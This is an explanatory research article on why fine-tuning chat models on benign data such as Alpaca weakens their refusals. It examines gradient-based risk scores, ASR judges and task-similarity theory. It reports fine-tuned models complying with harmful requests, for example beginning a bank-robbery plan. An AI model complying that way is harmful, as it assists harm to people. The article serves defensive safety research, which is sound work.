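# Task similarity and gradient interference as predictors of which fine-tuning data erodes safety

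## What does it mean for fine-tuning to erode a model's safety?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model, usually on a smaller dataset and for one task, subject or style. Companies fine-tune chat models to match a house style or to do better at a single job, such as sorting insurance claims. These models have normally already been trained to refuse harmful requests. Safety erosion is an increase in how often they comply with such requests after fine-tuning. It can happen even when the fine-tuning data are benign, meaning that they contain no harmful requests or answers.

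Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, refused when a user asked for instructions on robbing a bank. After a short round of fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers, it responded to the same request with the first step of a plan. After equally long training on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, it still refused. Neither dataset is about robbery. Researchers would like to know why only Alpaca did damage, and whether anyone could have predicted the difference before training.

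### Refusals, weights and gradients

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the weights on a vast body of text, which produces a fluent model that does not consistently refuse harmful requests. They then give it safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, and direct preference optimization trains the model directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer. All of these methods encode refusal in the same weights that hold everything else the model can do.

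Customers who adapt a finished model mostly use supervised fine-tuning too. Suppose their dataset has $m$ examples, each with a request $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Training then looks for weights $\theta$ that lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid u_i; \theta),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the target answer. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and in practice each step uses a small batch of examples. No term in this loss concerns refusals. If the steps that make Alpaca's answers likelier also happen to make refusals less likely, nothing in the procedure corrects for it. Alssum and colleagues class the result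 as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of performance on an earlier task through training on a later one, with safety training as the earlier task and the customer's data as the later.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. For a weight matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model computes with $W + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but at rank 16 LoRA trains only about 131,000 numbers for it. LoRA is the common choice in experiments because it trains so few numbers, but it does nothing in particular to preserve the model's refusals.

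A model's representation of a text is the internal activations that the text produces at each layer and token. Researchers can read these with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the activations. Cao and colleagues fitted probes that separate harmful from harmless requests in the original chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, including models that complied with most harmful requests. At the last position before the answer, however, harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, and the shift was larger in models whose refusals had weakened more. "Forgetting" therefore describes the change only loosely, because the activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but that distinction is less strongly connected to refusal. A probe cannot show that the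 model uses the information it reads, though, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

### The finding of 2023 and its replication

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the effect widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and all the weights of Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The datasets were Alpaca, whose answers an earlier OpenAI model had written, and Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote by hand. They removed examples that touched on safety, which left about 50,000 in Alpaca and 14,624 in Dolly, and trained for a single pass over the data. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, in 11 categories taken from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade.

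| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting levels differ slightly between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instruction placed before the user's request. Openly harmful data do far more damage, as 100 harmful examples raised the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 91.8%, but a customer who fine-tunes on Alpaca or Dolly has no reason to expect any damage.

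The size of the damage also depended on the training settings. Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca ranged from 15.8% to 46.4%, depending on the learning rate and batch size. Longer training did not steadily increase the damage, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 31.8% after one pass over Alpaca and 23.0% after five.

Cao and colleagues found the same effect in newer models. They repeated the test on eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted refusal as weakened when compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. They trained seven of the models three times on each dataset with LoRA. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs and Dolly in 18 of 21, with a median rise of 22 points for each. The arithmetic problems in GSM8K mostly did not weaken refusal. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, an open model in which the same problems raised harmful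 compliance by 23 to 35 points. The damage evidently depends on both the data and the model, so a score based only on the text of the examples would miss cases like this one.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the process of fine-tuning erodes safety regardless of the data. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. Training on these answers eroded the model's safety much less than training on the originals, so something in the content or format of the data matters. If it didn't, a score computed from the data couldn't predict how much safety would erode.

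### Counting harmful answers

The usual measure of erosion is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. The name comes from research on deliberate attacks; with benign fine-tuning there need be no attacker. If a judge gives answer $i$ the label $\hat{y}_i = 1$ for harmful and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ prompts

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{y}_i.$$

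How much safety a model appears to lose depends on the test prompts and the judge. AdvBench contains 520 harmful instructions, and Qi and colleagues later released their set of 330 as HEx-PHI. HarmBench covers categories such as cybercrime, harassment and chemical weapons, but researchers often use only part of it. For example, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) uses the 240 prompts that remain after removing the copyright prompts from HarmBench's 320-prompt test set.

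Judges come in several kinds. A keyword judge looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as a success. A classifier is a model trained only to label answers; HarmBench has its own, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used. A language-model judge is a general model, such as GPT-4, that grades answers by written rules.

These judges can disagree widely about the same answers. Qi and colleagues ran several of them on the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning it for one pass over Alpaca. The keyword judge flagged about 45% of the answers, GPT-4 gave 32% the worst grade, and OpenAI's moderation tool, which mainly detects toxic or explicit language, flagged under 2%. The judges also disagreed about the increase from before training, which was 33 points for the keyword judge and 26 for GPT-4. Keyword judges err in both directions. When one prompt asked for a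 scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote an article explaining that the evidence shows no link, but the keyword judge counted it as a successful attack because it contained no apology. Another answer gave real help with smuggling but counted as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal".

Trained classifiers can also mislabel responses. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model then tended to answer everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter, and Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, labelled many of those letters unsafe. The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on one benchmark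 and less safe on another.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more generally that many conclusions from ASR comparisons rest on measurements that are not comparable or have low validity. An ASR of 30% in one paper and 50% in another may differ only because the papers used different judges. Comparisons within one experiment, with the same prompts and the same judge, are more reliable, and careful judges can agree closely. The two language models that Cao and colleagues used as judges agreed on 98.7% of the answers from LoRA-trained models. They agreed on only 93.3% after full fine-tuning, which had made the answers less fluent.

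### Three kinds of prediction

Content filters such as toxicity detectors can remove openly harmful examples, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, but they miss the benign examples that damage safety. Researchers have instead looked for a risk score that they can assign to an example or a dataset before training to rank it by how much it will erode safety. "Predicting erosion" covers three tasks of very different difficulty.

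The most modest task is to rank examples within one dataset, so that a developer could remove or inspect the riskiest few hundred out of 50,000. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) does this for Alpaca and Dolly. Nobody can observe the damage one example does in a run of thousands, so researchers usually check a ranking by training on a group of high-ranked examples and measuring their combined effect.

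Ranking whole datasets would help someone choosing between, for example, a set of arithmetic problems and a set of general instructions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) tries to do this by giving each of seven fine-tuning datasets one overlap score. With so few datasets, the scores are more likely to put them in the right order by chance. The OLMo result also suggests that an ordering that holds for one model may fail for another.

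Forecasting the size of the loss is harder still. A forecaster would have to predict, for example, that Llama-2-7b-Chat will go from 0.3% to about 16% on a given benchmark with a given judge. The learning rate and batch size alone can move that figure to 46%, so the forecaster needs the training recipe as well as the data. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, which changes such things as the order of the examples, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. This variation limits how precise a forecast can reliably be if it ignores the seed.

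For all three tasks, a prediction made "before training" may use the fine-tuning data, the planned recipe and the starting model, including its gradients, its representations and tests of how far its weights can be pushed before refusals fail. It may also use an anchor set, a small reference set of harmful or safe answers to compare with the training examples. It may not use the finished weights or anything measured on them. This rules out the probe reading just before the answer, which closely tracks the rise in harmful compliance across the 138 models of Cao and colleagues (a rank correlation of −0.87) but requires the fine-tuned model. Readings after 25 of 200 training steps already separated most of the runs that would end badly from those that would not, so they could provide a useful warning during training, but they aren't available before it starts.

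### Tests for a risk score

At a minimum, data with high risk scores should erode safety more than a random sample of the same size from the same source. This comparison is necessary because fine-tuning on almost any instruction data does some damage, so a high ASR after training on the top-scoring examples is not enough to show that the score works. Both groups also need the same training recipe, the same judge and several seeds. When He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples, five runs gave a mean ASR of 13.0% with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so chance variation in a single run could make a worthless score look good.

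Low-scoring data should also erode safety less than random data. A score can identify harmful data at the top of its range and still fail this test. He and colleagues tried a version based on gradient matching, which compares each example's gradient with those of a few harmful answers. The 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples produced an ASR of 46.6%, far above that of random data. The 100 lowest-scoring examples, which should have been the safest in the dataset, produced 53.1%. Filtering out the high-scoring examples would therefore have left other damaging examples in the dataset.

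Finally, the groups between the top and bottom should also erode safety in the order the score predicts. An uninformative score has a one in six chance of ordering three groups (top, random and bottom) correctly, but only a one in 120 chance with five. The middle groups also matter in practice, because a developer willing to discard a tenth of a dataset needs to know whether the next tenth is nearly as bad or hardly worse than average.

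## How can gradients show that learning one thing will damage another?

Researchers can use gradients to score training examples by risk, even when the examples never mention the behavior at risk, such as refusing to explain how to rob a bank. A fine-tuning example affects the model only by changing its weights, and anyone who knows how the weights will change can estimate the resulting change in loss on any other text.

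### The effect of one step

Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on an example $z$, which consists of a request and its answer. One training step on $z$ alone, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta)$.

Now take any other example $z'$. If the weights change only a little, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss on $z'$:

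$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \langle \nabla \ell(z';\theta),\; \theta' - \theta \rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Putting the training step in place of $\theta' - \theta$ gives

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla \ell(z;\theta),\; \nabla \ell(z';\theta)\rangle.$$

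The left side is the decrease in the loss on $z'$. When the inner product is positive, a step on $z$ also makes the answer in $z'$ more likely. When it is negative, the gradients conflict, and the step makes that answer less likely. When it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on $z'$. The formula is also symmetric, so if one step on an arithmetic problem harms a refusal, one step on the refusal harms the arithmetic by the same amount.

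Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient on $z'$ is (3, 4), and the learning rate is 0.01. The table shows what one step on each of several training examples would do. Its last column gives the cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths.

| Training example | Gradient | Inner product with (3, 4) | Change in loss on $z'$ | Cosine |
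|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 11 | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| B | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (2, −3) | −6 | +0.06 | −0.33 |
| D | (1, 0) | 3 | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| D, six times longer | (6, 0) | 18 | −0.18 | 0.60 |

### Why raw scores favour short answers

The gradients of examples A and $z'$ point in almost exactly the same direction, while D's gradient is much less aligned with that of $z'$. But when D's gradient is six times longer, D has the higher inner product. A ranking by raw inner products therefore depends on both the direction and the length of each gradient.

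In language models, a gradient's length depends heavily on the length of the answer. Training code usually averages the loss over an answer's tokens, so the gradient is an average of token gradients. These point in different directions and partly cancel, so their average gets shorter as the number of tokens grows. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, using answers from Qwen2.5 models. The gradient's length was about 180 for answers of around 250 tokens and about 90 for answers of around 1,000. This matches a length proportional to one over the square root of the number of tokens, which is what independent token gradients would produce. They aren't quite independent, but the relation held closely across all four groups of answer lengths.

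*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect in a method for picking the training data that will most improve a chosen skill. The method scores candidates by how well their gradients match those of a few examples of the skill. With raw inner products, the selected examples were less than a fifth as long as randomly chosen ones, and Llama-2-7B trained on them did worse than with random data on two of three benchmarks. With cosine similarity, it beat random data on all three by 2.6 to 3.7 points. After this normalising, the selected examples stayed short for a multiple-choice benchmark, where short answers suit the task, but their average length rose from 19 to 101 for a benchmark that needs written-out reasoning.

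Safety researchers ran into the same bias. He and colleagues found that unnormalised gradients favoured short sequences and produced selections that made little intuitive sense, so they adopted the normalisation from LESS. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored each example by the inner product of its gradient with itself, which is the gradient's squared norm. More than 90% of the top-scoring examples had very short answers, so the team added a term for answer length to offset this.

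Training on short answers can still damage safety. When Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on randomly chosen examples with answers of fewer than four tokens, its harmfulness score rose sharply, although its replies became too curt to be very useful. They attribute this to refusal depending mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, which are the only tokens that short answers train. Part of the apparent length artefact is therefore a real risk, and normalising can hide it. Normalising also discards the gradient's magnitude, which the first-order formula needs because a larger gradient moves the weights further in a single step. Xia and colleagues accept this, and attribute the problem to scoring whole answers rather than to the formula, since some tokens in an answer help and others don't. Scoring every token separately would take too much computation.

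### From preventing forgetting to tracing influence

Researchers in continual learning, who train one model on a series of tasks, used the inner product of gradients well before anyone applied it to refusals. They wanted to stop each new task from erasing what the model had learned from earlier ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced a method that stores a small set of examples from every past task. Before each step, the method computes the gradient $g$ on the new example and the gradient $g_k$ on the stored examples of each earlier task $k$. If $\langle g, g_k\rangle \geq 0$ for every $k$, it uses $g$ unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces $g$ with the closest vector whose inner product with every $g_k$ is nonnegative.

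With a single earlier task, finding that vector takes one line:

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{\langle g, g_k\rangle}{\lVert g_k\rVert^2}\, g_k.$$

In the two-weight model, example C conflicts with $z'$, and the formula turns (2, −3) into (2.72, −2.04), whose inner product with (3, 4) is zero. The model still learns most of C, but to first order the step no longer increases the loss on $z'$.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested Gradient Episodic Memory on 20 tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass per task, average accuracy was 53% with ordinary training and 86% with Gradient Episodic Memory. After five passes per task, ordinary training fell to 43%, and accuracy on earlier tasks had dropped by an average of 40 points since the model learned them. Gradient Episodic Memory reached 89%, with an average drop of 2 points. A model trained on all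 the tasks shuffled together was also 89% accurate, so blocking conflicting steps removed nearly all the forgetting in this setting.

The result depends on how many examples are stored in memory, because these few examples must represent a whole task. On a set of image-recognition tasks, accuracy was 65% with 5,120 stored examples and 49% with 200. Anchor sets in safety work have the same weakness and are often far smaller. He and colleagues used ten harmful requests by default.

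Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, wanted models in which conflict would seldom arise at all. They defined transfer between two examples as a positive inner product and interference as a negative one, then built the product into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell(z_i;\theta) + \ell(z_j;\theta) - \alpha\,\langle \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta), \nabla \ell(z_j;\theta)\rangle.$$

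The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the objective favours agreement. Optimising this objective directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so their algorithm, Meta-Experience Replay, approximates it. It mixes stored examples into training and, after each short run of steps, moves the weights only part of the way to where the run ended. On the rotated digits it retained 89.6% accuracy, against 87.6% for Gradient Episodic Memory. When each method could store only 200 examples, the figures were 77.4% and 67.4%.

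Riemer and colleagues also measured the gradients. In ordinary replay, which mixes in stored examples but does nothing to align gradients, the average inner product between the gradients of new and past examples was −1.65 on the rotated digits. With Meta-Experience Replay it was +0.02, and the sign changed in the same way on two other benchmarks. This supports the idea that agreement and retention go together. However, ordinary replay retained more than Gradient Episodic Memory despite its conflicting gradients, presumably because the model kept training on old examples, which repaired the damage.

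*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the projection formula to a model that trains on all its tasks at once, taking each pair of conflicting tasks in random order. On 20 image-classification tasks, one shared network trained with gradient surgery reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. In a simulated robotics benchmark, a shared network learned all ten manipulation tasks with gradient surgery and fewer than half with ordinary training.

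Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between two tasks' gradients becomes harmful when two other conditions also hold. One task's gradient must be much longer than the other's, so that it dominates the average, and the loss must curve steeply, so that a step helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other more. When the gradients merely conflict, averaging them is still the right way to lower the tasks' combined loss. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) questions their remedy, gradient surgery, because it has no clear objective at each step and because its reliance on a random order suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

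Gradient conflict can be defended as an ordinary trade-off only when both tasks contribute to the update. When a model is fine-tuned on customer data, refusals contribute nothing to the update, so the situation resembles the extreme case in which one task dominates the other.

Gradient Episodic Memory, Meta-Experience Replay and gradient surgery all change how a model trains. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used the inner product to explain a run that has already happened. Their method, TracIn, adds up the estimated effect of $z$ on $z'$ over every step $t$ that used $z$:

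$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \eta_t\,\langle \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t),\; \nabla \ell(z';\theta_t)\rangle.$$

Examples with a positive total are proponents of $z'$, and those with a negative total are opponents. Since nobody stores the weights at every step, the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

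Garima and colleagues tested the first-order estimate in a small digit-recognition network, where the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. They also mislabelled a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two rival methods. This is good evidence that summed inner products can identify unusual training examples, though these networks were far smaller than a chat model.

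### Harmful answers and refusals

In the safety case, $z$ is an example in the customer's dataset and $z'$ comes from an anchor set. The two natural choices for $z'$ are a harmful request followed by a harmful answer and the same request followed by a refusal. If $z'$ contains the harmful answer, the warning sign is that the gradients agree, because a step on $z$ then makes that answer more likely. If $z'$ contains the refusal, the warning sign is that they conflict, because the step then makes the refusal less likely.

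A model can give countless replies to a request, so making one more likely need not make another particular one less likely. A harmful answer and a refusal also share features, such as fluent English and a reference to the request, and training can make both replies more likely at once. Suppose, in the two-weight model, that the harmful answer has gradient (3, 4) and the refusal has gradient (4, −3).

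| Training example | Inner product with harmful answer | Inner product with refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 2) | 11 | −2 | 13 |
| D (1, 0) | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| E (−4, 1) | −8 | −19 | 11 |

A makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. D makes both more likely, the refusal slightly more so. E makes both less likely, but it reduces the refusal's likelihood far more. A score based only on harmful answers would still rate E the safest of the three. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the whole answer, the difference in the last column, multiplied by $\eta$, is the change in $\log(p_{\text{harmful}}/p_{\text{refusal}})$. By that measure, E is almost as risky as A.

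When He and colleagues ranked examples by comparing their gradients only with those of harmful answers, they found severe damage at both ends of the ranking. They could only speculate about the cause, but examples like E would explain it. To address this, they used a two-sided score that subtracts similarity to safe answers.

An average over a dataset can also hide conflict in individual examples. In *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), the gradient of a purely benign dataset had a cosine of 0.02 with the gradient of safety examples, compared with −0.16 when all the customer's data were harmful. By the sign rule, benign data with a cosine that close to zero should not change refusals. When benign data do erode safety, either a minority of examples conflicts strongly with refusals, or the damage comes from something the first-order estimate leaves out. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*,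 Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that conflict is not the primary cause.

### What the estimate assumes

The formula is accurate only for small steps. Suppose the loss on $z'$ is $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$ and the weights are at (3, 4), which gives the gradient used above. For a step on example A with a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.11, and it actually falls by 0.10975. With a learning rate of 5, the formula predicts a fall of 55, but the step overshoots and the loss rises by 7.5. Real learning rates are small, and the 0.978 correlation suggests that the error from one step is often tolerable.

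Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, however, and each one changes the gradients. TracIn can follow these changes because it uses checkpoints from the run. A risk score computed before training can use only the starting weights, and training that begins in a harmless direction may later become harmful. LESS, Xia and colleagues' method for choosing useful data, first trains briefly on a random 5% of the dataset and takes its gradients from four checkpoints of that run. Data chosen this way gave an average benchmark score of 49.3. Using gradients from the original model gave 46.2, hardly better than the 46.0 from random data. He and colleagues use only gradients from the start of training, but they fine-tune on just 100 examples, so their models have less time to change.

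Summing over steps also assumes that influences add up. It gives two copies of an example twice the influence of one, although the second copy teaches the model little. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, lists declining effectiveness over longer training and a bias towards short sequences as known weaknesses of one-step scores.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers typically train language models with Adam, as *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) points out. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, $m$, and of their squares, $v$, and moves each weight by roughly $-\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$. Weights with consistently small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones, and early in training each weight's step depends almost entirely on the sign of its gradient. This can turn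 a predicted conflict into agreement. For example, a training gradient of (−3, 1) has an inner product of −5 with (3, 4), which indicates conflict, but replacing the training gradient with its signs, (−1, 1), gives an inner product of +1, which indicates agreement.

LESS corrects for this by replacing the training example's plain gradient with Adam's actual update. In a comparison where the warm-up run covered the whole dataset, the corrected version averaged 50.5, the plain gradient 49.7 and the sign of the gradient 47.8. The plain gradient kept most of the benefit, so the choice of optimiser looks like a smaller problem than the change in gradients during training.

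Gradient comparisons assume that loss can stand in for behaviour, and this is the hardest assumption to check. Suppose a model always picks the most likely next token, and its reply to a harmful request will open with either a refusal or "Sure". If training raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.01% to 0.1%, the loss on that token falls by 2.3 and the model still refuses. If the probability goes from 45% to 55%, the loss falls by only 0.2, but the model now complies. An inner product of gradients estimates the fall in loss but does not measure how close the model already was to switching. Xia and colleagues saw a milder version of this in ordinary tasks, where a lower loss did not always bring higher accuracy. He and colleagues warn that a lower loss on harmful answers may not mean that attacks succeed more often. They compute their gradients on the first ten tokens of each answer, where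 a model usually shows whether it will refuse.

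## Is forgetting worse when the new task is similar or different?

Task similarity would be a convenient substitute for comparing gradients, which requires running the model forwards and backwards on every example. But a similar new task might do little harm because it uses the same skills as the old one, or it might do the most harm because it changes the same weights. Experiments on small networks have supported both possibilities.

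### The peak at intermediate similarity

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found the contradiction within a single dataset, CIFAR-10, whose photographs show either animals or vehicles. They trained networks to tell two animals apart, such as deer and dogs, and then trained the same networks on a second pair. The networks forgot less when the second pair was also animals (cats and horses) than when it was vehicles (planes and cars). But when the first task was to classify deer, dogs, ships and trucks, later training on cats and horses damaged the animal classes more than the vehicle classes.

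Ramasesh and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are in the network's internal features, which are shaped by the first round of training. If a network has only learned to separate deer from dogs, its training hasn't pushed it to represent vehicles differently from animals, so planes and cars activate many of the same features as deer and dogs. The four-class task does separate the two groups, so later training on cats leaves the features for ships mostly unchanged. To test this explanation, they added a third class of assorted images, labelled "other", to the two-class task. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it forgot less.

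They then varied similarity continuously by mixing first-task data into a dissimilar second task. Each training image was a blend, $\lambda x^{(2)} + (1-\lambda)x^{(1)}$, of a new image and an old one, with the labels blended in the same proportion. The second task repeats the first at $\lambda = 0$ and is entirely new at $\lambda = 1$. Forgetting was worst at intermediate values of $\lambda$. This result isn't evidence against replay, which keeps old examples whole and with their original labels.

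A simplified model, in which the second task changes only the network's last layer, accounts for the peak. If $g(x)$ is the vector of features for input $x$, one step on a new example $x'$ changes the output $f(x)$ on an old example by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\, \langle g(x), g(x')\rangle\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}.$$

If the two tasks share no features, training on the second doesn't change the network's output on the first. Overlap is therefore necessary for forgetting in this model but not sufficient, because a second task identical to the first overlaps with it completely and only gives the network more practice.

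Freezing the features is a reasonable simplification because the layers nearest the output changed most. In one network, accuracy on the first task fell from 77.1% to 59.2% after training on the second, but a new linear classifier fitted to the network's internal activations reached 75.9%.

### Same features, different output

A linear model with two weights is enough to show when overlap does harm. Its output is $w \cdot x$. The first task is a single example with input (1, 0) and target +1, and training from zero gives the weights (1, 0). The second task is also a single example, with an input $x'$ of length one and a target $y'$. Gradient descent can move the weights only along $x'$, and it stops when the output is correct, so the new weights are

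$$w' = w + (y' - w\cdot x')\,x'.$$

If $x' = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $y' = -1$, the output on $x'$ starts at 0.6 and has to fall by 1.6, so the weights become (1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28). The output on the first example drops from 1 to 0.04. The table gives the results for three degrees of overlap.

| Second input | Overlap with first | Second target | Final weights | Output on first example | Squared error |
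|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | +1 | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 0.06 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | +1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | −1 | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 4 |

When both tasks require the same output, forgetting is zero with no overlap or full overlap, and slight in between. When they require opposite outputs, forgetting grows with overlap, and at full overlap it is about 70 times as large as the error in the middle row of the same-target group. This happens because a shared feature has only one weight. If the tasks require different outputs, the model can learn the second only by overwriting the weight used for the first. With partial overlap, some of the change goes into a weight that the first task doesn't use.

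Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, derived the general version for linear networks that learn two random tasks. Let $\rho_a$ be the correlation between the tasks' input features and $\rho_b$ the correlation between their readouts, meaning the mappings from features to outputs. The share of first-task performance that survives is, on average,

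$$1 - \rho_a^2(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1).$$

A value of 1 means that the network has forgotten nothing, and 0 means that it is no better at the first task than before any training. When the two tasks have unrelated features ($\rho_a = 0$), the value is 1 whatever the readouts. Half-correlated features with identical readouts give 0.94, the lowest value possible when the readouts match. Identical features with unrelated readouts give −1, so the network is worse at the first task than before any training. In a test on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels between tasks left retention high, while changing the required outputs pushed it below chance. The well-known peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity is therefore small in this model compared with the effect of changing the outputs.

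Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) separated the same two kinds of similarity in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* and found a more complicated pattern. They trained a "student" network to imitate one fixed "teacher" network and then another, so they could control exactly how similar the tasks were. When they varied only the features, the student forgot most when the teachers' features were moderately similar. They suggest that each hidden unit can specialise in one teacher when the teachers are unrelated, and that correlated teachers are harder to keep separate.

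When the readouts varied as well, the answer depended on when forgetting was measured. Peak forgetting during training was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts were identical, whereas forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the tasks were identical. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two tasks' features and readouts were about equally similar, rather than when the features matched and the readouts differed.

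The most likely reason Lee and colleagues disagree with Hiratani is that they gave the student network a separate output layer for each task, so training on one task never changed the other's output weights. A chat model produces refusals and ordinary answers through the same output layer, so Hiratani's network is the closer analogy.

More recent work also links forgetting to conflicting outputs. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) varies how much two tasks' features overlap and whether those features contribute to the output in the same direction. It reports high forgetting when the contributions are opposed. Some accuracy was lost even when features and contributions matched completely, because the second task had strengthened the shared features and a probe calibrated to their earlier, smaller values no longer read them correctly.

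### Exact results for linear models

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked how the peak depends on spare capacity. Their second task keeps the labels of the first but rotates its inputs at random within a fraction $\alpha$ of the dimensions, so a higher $\alpha$ means less similar tasks. They obtained an exact expression for the average forgetting on the worst-case dataset, scaled to the size of the problem. It has two simple extremes:

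- With far more weights than the data need, forgetting is $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$. It is zero for identical and for completely rotated tasks, and peaks at 0.0625 when $\alpha = 0.5$.
- With only just enough weights to fit the data, forgetting is $2\alpha$, so it rises steadily as the tasks become less similar.

The first formula also gives the same-target rows of the two-weight example when $\alpha$ equals one minus the overlap. In the second case, the first task uses every direction in weight space, so even an unrelated task must disturb it.

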